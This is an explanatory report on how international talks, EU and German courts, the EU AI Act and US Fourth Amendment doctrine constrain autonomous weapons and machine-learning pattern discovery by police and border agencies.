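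The terms returned in the draft report of July 2026, which the ICRC's working paper describes. Paragraph 32 kept the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c) required that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates at the last session disagreed over details. In a debate recorded in a United Nations transcript, a speaker called these terms a foundation for meaningful human control and asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

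The last week brought further changes. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It does not mention explainability, though a short summary could easily omit it. Explainability would be a different requirement, because tests can reveal the effects of a black box without explaining how it produces them.

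The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a weapon from extending its own search area or adding bridges to a list of targets that contained only tanks. It is less clear whether it would stop the target-recognition model from changing what it treats as a tank, since the written parameters would stay the same even as the set of objects under attack changed. A clearer rule would also bar changes to the target-recognition model during a mission.

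Some provision on mission parameters seems to have survived until the final day. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said hours before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. It added that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Under this reading, an army could satisfy the paragraph largely by setting limits before launch.

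The December draft does not treat supervised and unsupervised learning differently. It regulates effects, so it applies to any technique, including those not yet invented. But evidence that a weapon's effects can be anticipated is much easier to produce for some techniques than for others, so a state that took the word "anticipated" seriously would find it hard to approve a weapon that attacks outliers.

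### The review conference of November 2026

The September report left the next step to the parties' review conference in November. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly had also called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but considered it a good enough foundation.

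Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on binding rules. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. The total overstates firm support because it includes states that were only open to negotiations, but it shows that most participants did not share the objectors' view.

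The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. In September it had told the other parties that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The two countries' argument has some force, since the rules of distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that states wrote those rules for human decisions. An engineer also can't tell from a general duty to take feasible precautions how many test cases are enough or whether a model may retrain itself in the field.

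The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a proposal. On 21 November they gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

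Until at least 2028, armies will be subject to existing law and their own national policies. Anything the group produces will need the consent of the United States and Russia, which makes general wording about anticipating effects more likely than a specific ban on weapons that learn in use. Such a ban would need a definition of learning and a way for other states to check compliance.

### Systems that only recommend targets

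The report adopted in September describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Israel's Lavender would fall outside this description if, as the Israeli military says, people decide on each attack. The NSA's courier model and any other program that only produces a list would also fall outside it. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

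Suppose an army uses one recognition model in two ways. In the first, a drone carries the model and attacks the vehicles the model selects. In the second, an officer receives the same selections, approves each after 20 seconds and orders an aircraft to strike. The errors could be almost identical, but only the first is an autonomous weapon under this wording. Rules that applied only to the first would give armies a reason to add a hurried approval, which may not make the attacks more accurate.

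In den Bosch's account of the text before its adoption suggests another gap. The text covers a weapon if people give it a category, such as tanks, and it decides which objects in that category to attack. By contrast, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If a clustering program proposes 12 vehicles as a convoy and an officer approves the list, it is debatable whether the officer has determined the group. If so, the weapon that attacks the vehicles may fall outside the text, even though a machine found the pattern and nobody checked what the vehicles had in common.

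EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, argues that the adopted wording could cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The final text refers to components "operating together", which could include a sensor or an analysis program that only occasionally supplies targets to an autonomous weapon. A state might then have to review such a program under Article 36. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Even on Sari's broad reading, a program would be covered only as part of a network that includes an autonomous weapon, so one that sends its list to pilots would still not be covered.

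An officer who approves a strike must verify the target and weigh the expected harm, whatever software proposed it, but there is no obligation to test and review the software itself. States could address this without a new treaty. Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should use it to review decision-support systems that shape attacks. Her argument is persuasive for a system that ranks people as targets, but less so for one that translates messages. A mistranslation can also lead to a strike, though, so states would have to decide how directly a program must contribute to an attack to require review.

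SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and recommends that states consider a separate international process for the latter, though it acknowledges that either approach has trade-offs. It also advises states to apply what they have learned about human oversight, legal compliance and accountability for autonomous weapons, and to commission research on problems that the autonomous weapons talks have not covered. Parts of the December draft, such as its measures against biased data and automation bias, could be reused with little change. A separate process would avoid adding to the expert group's already large task before 2028, but it could take another decade.

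A US-led political declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, covers other systems as well as weapons. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites concerns that AI may supply inaccurate information and that users may not understand a system's limitations. The declaration's measures include testing systems throughout their life and monitoring self-learning systems to ensure that updates have not weakened critical safety features. These measures address continued learning more directly than the Geneva draft's wording on mission parameters, and they would apply to suspicion scores as well as missiles. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and endorsing states do not have to disclose their test results.

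## Legal limits on pattern discovery by police and border agencies

The US-led declaration on military AI is not legally binding, but police and border agencies must follow constitutions and statutes that courts enforce. These laws rarely mention supervised or unsupervised learning. Judges and legislators have instead asked who set the criteria for suspicion, whether a system can change them by itself, whether anyone can explain a match, and which facts justified examining a person.

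### Air passenger data in the EU

Airlines send EU governments a Passenger Name Record (PNR) for everyone who flies into or out of the EU. It covers the itinerary, payment, baggage and anyone on the same booking. Under a directive adopted in 2016, a national passenger information unit compares these records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to pick out people the police do not yet know. Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), by the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought a last-minute ticket with cash.

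Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), decided on 21 June, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive, but only by reading many limits into it.

A member of the unit's staff must individually review each hit the program produces before passing it to the police. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the program identified. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, and probably lower, since a passenger whom a reviewer passes on may still be innocent. The figure also combines database matches with matches on criteria, so precision for the criteria alone could be much lower. For example, if 5,000 of 6,000 hits came from databases, and reviewers confirmed 990 of those but only 10 of the 1,000 criteria hits, the overall rate would still be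 one in six.

The court accepted that the number of false positives was "fairly substantial", but found the system suitable for its purpose because it had already identified passengers who presented a risk and because people check the results. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, objects that the court never said how many false positives would be too many. It adds that when a system searches for a few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers, most matches will almost inevitably be false, however carefully staff follow the procedures.

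### What paragraph 194 rules out

In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out the use of AI in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", in particular the criteria and their weights.

The reference to weights is important because changing them can change who gets flagged even if the criteria stay the same. Suppose a program gives one point each for a late booking, a cash payment and a suspicious route, and flags anyone with at least two points. If it learns from recent confirmed cases and raises a late booking to two points, it will flag everyone who books late. If 800 of 10,000 passengers book late and only 60 of them meet another criterion, the number of late bookers flagged rises from 60 to 800.

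Paragraph 195 gives a second reason, which is that the opacity of AI technology might make it impossible to understand why a program arrived at a match. A reviewer could then not check the match properly, and a passenger could not effectively challenge it in court. The court took this point from its Advocate General, who advises it before judgment. He had argued that human review works only if people can understand why the algorithm produced a match, according to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*.

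Lawyers disagree about whether these paragraphs ban all machine learning in passenger screening or only systems that update themselves. The table applies both readings of paragraph 194 to five possible systems, and its last column covers the problem in paragraph 195.

| System | Ruled out if the ban covers all machine learning | Ruled out if the ban covers only unreviewed changes | Can staff explain a match? |
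|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that officers wrote | No | No | Yes |
| Short decision tree learned from past cases, then frozen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large neural network learned from past cases, then frozen | Yes | No | Often not |
| Frozen score of how unusual a trip is | Yes | No | They can say why the trip is unusual, but not why it is suspicious |
| Points system that resets its own weights every night | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the unit keeps every version |

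Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the judgment narrowly, as prohibiting algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement or that are too opaque for an effective legal challenge. He writes that this may cover most AI software available in 2022, but that supervised methods that combine learning with human intervention could be allowed, as could future systems that give satisfactory reasons. He worries that security agencies could get around the prohibition by choosing a kind of AI that it doesn't cover.

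Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the findings a "de facto ban" only to the extent that machine learning fails to guarantee people an effective remedy. She replies to Thönnes that finding the right AI would not be easy. Even if designers choose the features beforehand, the rules a model learns from them are not necessarily pre-determined. A mathematical explanation of a model may satisfy an engineer without giving a passenger the reasons the law requires.

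The narrow reading fits paragraph 194 better, because the court would not have needed to describe systems that modify themselves without review if it had meant to exclude every learned model. A frozen decision tree's criteria and weights are fixed before the passenger arrives at the airport. An agency can choose such a model, so Kuşkonmaz's further argument, that automated systems continuously receive new data and therefore always update their rules, applies only to self-updating systems. The broad reading has some support, because the court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems" as though the two were the same.

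In practice, the two readings lead to different results less often than the table suggests. A frozen neural network passes the narrow test in paragraph 194 but would probably fail because of paragraph 195. The unusualness score fails for a different reason. The court requires criteria to target people "who might be reasonably suspected" of terrorism or serious crime, and to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. A score that measures only how rare a journey is does neither, even if the agency freezes it, publishes the formula and explains every result.

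Authorities might be able to use unsupervised learning lawfully if a clustering program suggested a pattern and officers then investigated some cases, decided whether the pattern was related to crime, and wrote their own rule. The CJEU allows units to rely on features of passengers' conduct that the authorities' findings and experience connect with serious crime, and it does not discuss where officers may get the initial idea for a rule. But if officers copied out forty learned conditions that none of them understood, the resulting rule would be pre-determined in little more than name.

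### Criteria that people write

Requiring people to set or check the criteria does not prevent discrimination. Gerards objects that people are prone to stereotypes too, so the court's approach may replace one risk of discrimination with another. She also sees no obvious reason why human profiling would produce fewer errors or be more transparent.

She is right that the court offers no evidence on this. A neutrally worded rule against late bookers who pay cash might flag 4% of passengers from a community where many people use cash and only 0.4% of everyone else. The court recognises this danger and interprets the directive as forbidding indirect discrimination, so even a neutrally worded criterion must not put people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or religion, at a particular disadvantage.

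A written rule is at least easier to test, because an outsider can read it, change one condition and count how many passengers drop off the list. But finding the difference between 4% and 0.4% also requires knowing each passenger's group, and the directive forbids processing such sensitive data. The National Physical Laboratory found the disparities in police face recognition only because its volunteers had described their own ethnicity. A passenger information unit might need a similar study with volunteers.

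Gerards puts more trust in the judgment's procedural safeguards. National law must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for checking a match, and the unit must document both the automated processing and the review. If the authorities decide against a passenger, they must enable that person to understand how the criteria and programs work, but they don't necessarily have to disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure. A court that reviews the decision must be able to examine the criteria and the programs. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at stake. Gerards would have liked the judgment to also require safeguards against discrimination in the training of the algorithm itself.

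These safeguards depend on what reviewers can do with a match. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that staff who face thousands of false matches will engage seriously with the results. They also cite research on selective adherence, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it agrees with one's prejudices. A reviewer with this tendency might reject many false matches, and so appear independent, but approve most of those that concern an unpopular minority. An inspector could look for this by comparing rejection rates between groups, but would again need to know each passenger's group.

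### The German judgment on police data analysis

Hesse's police bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and run it under the name hessenDATA. It links police databases that used to be separate, and officers can add material such as data from seized phones. Hesse's government argued that valuable warnings had gone unnoticed because the old systems did not work together, and cited the police's failures to share information during the neo-Nazi group NSU's murders. By late 2022, officers were using the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it.

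On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the laws behind hessenDATA and on a nearly identical law in Hamburg, which the police there had not yet used. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court held that such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination (control over the use of one's personal data) of everyone whose data the police process. It accepted that making the police more effective is a legitimate aim, and did not forbid data analysis in general. But lawful collection of each record is not enough to justify the analysis, because linking old records can produce new suspicions and even personality profiles.

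The court set out a sliding scale. The more severe the interference, the stronger the reasons the police need.

| Severity of the analysis | What can justify it |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because it can produce profiles of people's movements | An identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the law restricts the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight or the protection of especially important interests |
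| Reveals no more than officers could find slowly by hand, or only identifies dangerous places | Respecting the purpose for which the police collected the data may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts. The police must at least be able to say what type of incident might occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time, and they must be able to identify the people likely to be involved precisely enough to direct the measure mostly at them. General experience, such as knowing that smugglers use a certain road, is not enough.

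The court's comments on method come closest to describing unsupervised learning. The court considered a search more intrusive the less it relies on facts about a particular case, especially if it looks only for "distinctive statistical features" in the data. An officer investigating thefts from five depots starts from facts when asking which known vehicles were near all five. If the officer instead asks the program to find anything unusual in two million records, any connection between a person and a danger appears only during the analysis. The court held that the police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits their methods.

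This test applies whether or not the software learns. A clustering program that no longer updates could fail it, and so could a simple statistical query that lists the most unusual phone users. The German judgment therefore limits pattern discovery more directly than paragraph 194 of the EU judgment, which concerns systems that change their own criteria.

The German court dealt separately with self-learning systems. These systems can refine the profiles that officers use or create new ones, and may move so far from their original programming that the state can no longer oversee them. The court allowed them in police work only with "special procedural safeguards", and cited the EU judgment on the difficulty of checking their results. It did not specify those safeguards, because the complaints had not properly raised the question. It also warned that fixed programs can be too complex for users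 or affected people to scrutinise, and that more complex software may require the state to monitor its performance over time.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down only the power to analyse data as a precaution against future crimes, before any identifiable danger exists. Police could still analyse data to avert a danger. GFF, a German civil rights organisation that supported the complaints, describes the ruling more broadly in *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, writing that the court declared the powers in both states unconstitutional. The precautionary power accounted for 12,000 of the 14,000 annual cases in Hesse. Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions, including a written justification in every case.

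### German laws and bills since 2023

The court explained at length how legislators could make data analysis less intrusive, for example by leaving out data on people who are not suspects. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of these options. The disputes have continued in several states:

- Hesse amended its law in 2023. GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024, arguing that the legislature had left essential rules to the police themselves, and the case is still pending. The court has received a statement from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. In it, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) address the law's openness to different methods of analysis and whether anyone can audit the software.
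- Bavaria's police use a Palantir platform called VeRA. In July 2025 the lawyer Bijan Moini filed a complaint on behalf of eight people (Moini, 2025, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*), which is also pending. Officers use the platform for property crimes as well, according to heise's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*.
- North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the constitutional court declined to hear GFF's complaint. A refusal of this kind does not amount to approval of the new law.
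- Lower Saxony has a bill that Pfeffer (2026), in a statement on the draft, describes as granting an extremely intrusive power.

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and criminal investigators. The bills had their first reading in July 2026, when campaigners presented more than 167,000 signatures against them (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026). On 20 October the powers were still only planned (Bundestag, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026). The government told the Bundestag that it had not chosen any analysis software for the two police forces.

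Critics think the bills repeat the faults of the earlier state laws. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the proposed rules for criminal investigations set the threshold too low and do not require a judge's approval. She adds that the technology increasingly helps decide which patterns count as suspicious. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the bills for the BKA and Federal Police leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

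According to GFF, the April 2026 drafts also allowed the police to give their data to private companies for training AI. This creates a further problem for the court's case-by-case approach. The police can justify a search with the facts of one investigation, but a company training a model on police files uses the records of many people, including witnesses and victims, for investigations that have not begun.

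### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their use. Article 5 forbids using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour or movements. The ban has applied since February 2025 and does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

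This article would prohibit a program that used phone records alone to score every resident's likelihood of becoming a burglar, but not one that helped detectives sort evidence about a man seen leaving a burgled house. Many other cases are less clear. A police force could add an officer's impression to a score and argue that the assessment no longer relies "solely" on profiling. An agency could also say that its travel model detects smuggling in progress rather than predicting a future crime. The preamble exempts tools that estimate where customs officers will find drugs, for instance from known trafficking routes, provided that the tools do not profile individuals. This exemption would probably cover a score for a shipping route but not one for a named driver.

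Uses outside the ban may still be on the Act's high-risk list. For law enforcement, the list includes assessing the risk of offending when the assessment is not based solely on profiling, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. For border control, it includes assessing the security risk that a traveller poses. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) concludes that police data analysis tools regularly count as high-risk. But the Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The Act would therefore not cover an officer's written rule for flagging passengers, although Gerards points out that it may discriminate just as much.

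Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and declare how accurate the system is. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which would help with the problem that passenger information units face. Accuracy is straightforward to declare for a face matcher but difficult for an anomaly detector, because its developers have no labels to test it against.

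Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who supervise them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law may waive this requirement for police and border agencies if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

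These duties could help a reviewer, but an officer who reviews an outlier flag would still be unable to tell whether the driver is a smuggler. The Act gives a person affected by a high-risk decision a right to an explanation of the system's role, though other laws may provide exceptions. It does not require a second, independent source of evidence before a stop.

The Act also allows systems to keep learning after their release. Developers must guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its later training data. They need a new assessment for any substantial change that they didn't specify in the original one. These rules are more permissive than the CJEU's rule for passenger data, but they do not replace it. According to the preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation.

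Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban in Article 5 remains in effect. Until December 2027, an EU police force that buys an analysis platform must determine what safeguards it needs mainly from data protection law, national police law and judgments such as the two above.

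The Act permanently excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency in Europe could build a model like the NSA's courier search without meeting any of these duties. If police later used the same model to investigate crimes, the Act would apply to that use, even if the model made the same errors in both settings.

### Specific facts for a stop in the United States

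The United States has no general law on police algorithms comparable to the AI Act. The main constitutional limit on stopping a suspect is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. This standard, called reasonable suspicion, also applies to the Border Patrol's roving patrols. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the court held that agents could not stop a car just because its occupants looked Mexican, but allowed them to consider the usual traffic on a road, the driver's behaviour and other facts.

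Reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than a 50% chance of wrongdoing, but the court has refused to express it as a number. Knowing an algorithm's precision therefore doesn't automatically settle whether its flags meet the standard. If only ten of 1,000 flagged vehicles carry drugs, the flag alone looks like a very weak reason to stop any of them. It is harder to say whether a much more accurate pattern would be enough to justify a stop on its own.

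In two older cases about drug courier profiles, the court's decision depended on the specific facts. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), agents stopped a man who arrived early in the morning from a city known for cocaine, carried only a shoulder bag, and seemed to conceal that he was travelling with someone. The court found that most of these facts described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the traveller had paid $2,100 in cash for tickets, used a name that did not match his telephone listing, and flown from Honolulu to Miami for a stay of only 48 hours. The court upheld that stop and said the facts kept their value as evidence even though they also appeared in a profile.

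Supporters of statistical suspicion can build on *Sokolow*. Like a model's prediction, an officer's hunch about a short trip is a judgment from past cases, but nobody has measured how often the hunch is right. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the court allowed a Border Patrol agent to combine several facts that each had an innocent explanation, much as a model combines its features. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), it let a deputy stop a truck because its owner's licence had been revoked, on the assumption that the owner was probably driving. The majority wrote that officers may rely on probabilities. Justice Sotomayor dissented, warning that the decision could lead to stops based only on a demographic profile.

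But in *Glover* the deputy knew a specific fact about the owner, and the inference from it was easy to understand. An unusual route is also a specific fact that an agent can state, but it doesn't by itself point to a crime. With an opaque model, the agent may be able to state only the score. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in 2017 that accuracy is not enough, and that officials must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing. An explanation lets a driver respond. If the stated reason is a night near the border, an oil industry salesman can explain that his job took him there, but he wouldn't know what to explain if the agent gave only a score of 0.93.

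Michael Rich took a middle position in 2016, arguing that an algorithm's prediction can contribute to suspicion but cannot establish it alone, because the law requires officers to consider all the circumstances and a program uses only the data it receives. This position seems to fit the existing cases best. If a model flags a van for its route, its data does not include the family and camping gear the officer has just seen inside.

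Jane Bambauer raised a different objection in 2015. She argued that courts, which usually ask how likely it is that a particular suspect is guilty, should also consider how many innocent people a method exposes to searches. A method that stops ten drivers and catches four smugglers has the same precision as one that stops 10,000 and catches 4,000, but the second stops 6,000 innocent people instead of six. An automated system can make such an expansion easy, whereas the number of officers limits how many hunches a police force can follow.

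If courts accept patterns as evidence, they will need a way to judge how reliable those patterns are. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-sniffing dog, the Supreme Court held that good results in a controlled test can be enough to trust the dog's alerts. It considered records from the street a poorer guide, partly because they rarely reveal the drugs that a dog missed. The same reasoning favours testing a travel model on cases with known answers, but testers would have to invent the smuggler's journeys, whereas a dog's trainer can hide real drugs. Defendants may also challenge a dog's reliability by questioning its handler, but they would have little basis for challenging a model if the agency kept its algorithm secret.

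Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may stop someone at another department's request without knowing the reasons, but the stop is lawful only if that department had reasonable suspicion. If the Border Patrol asked another force to stop someone based purely on a travel pattern, the stop's legality would therefore depend on whether the pattern amounted to reasonable suspicion, just as it would if Border Patrol agents made the stop themselves.

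Courts seldom have to decide whether a pattern justifies a stop, because the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver committed a traffic offence, even if the officer had a different motive. An officer who receives a tip can follow the car until the driver exceeds the speed limit or forgets to signal, and stop the driver for that offence. The officer may then question the driver, ask for consent to a search or look for new grounds for suspicion, and the prosecution need not defend the pattern that prompted the stop. In Schott's case, the dispute was about whether he had crossed a line on the road.
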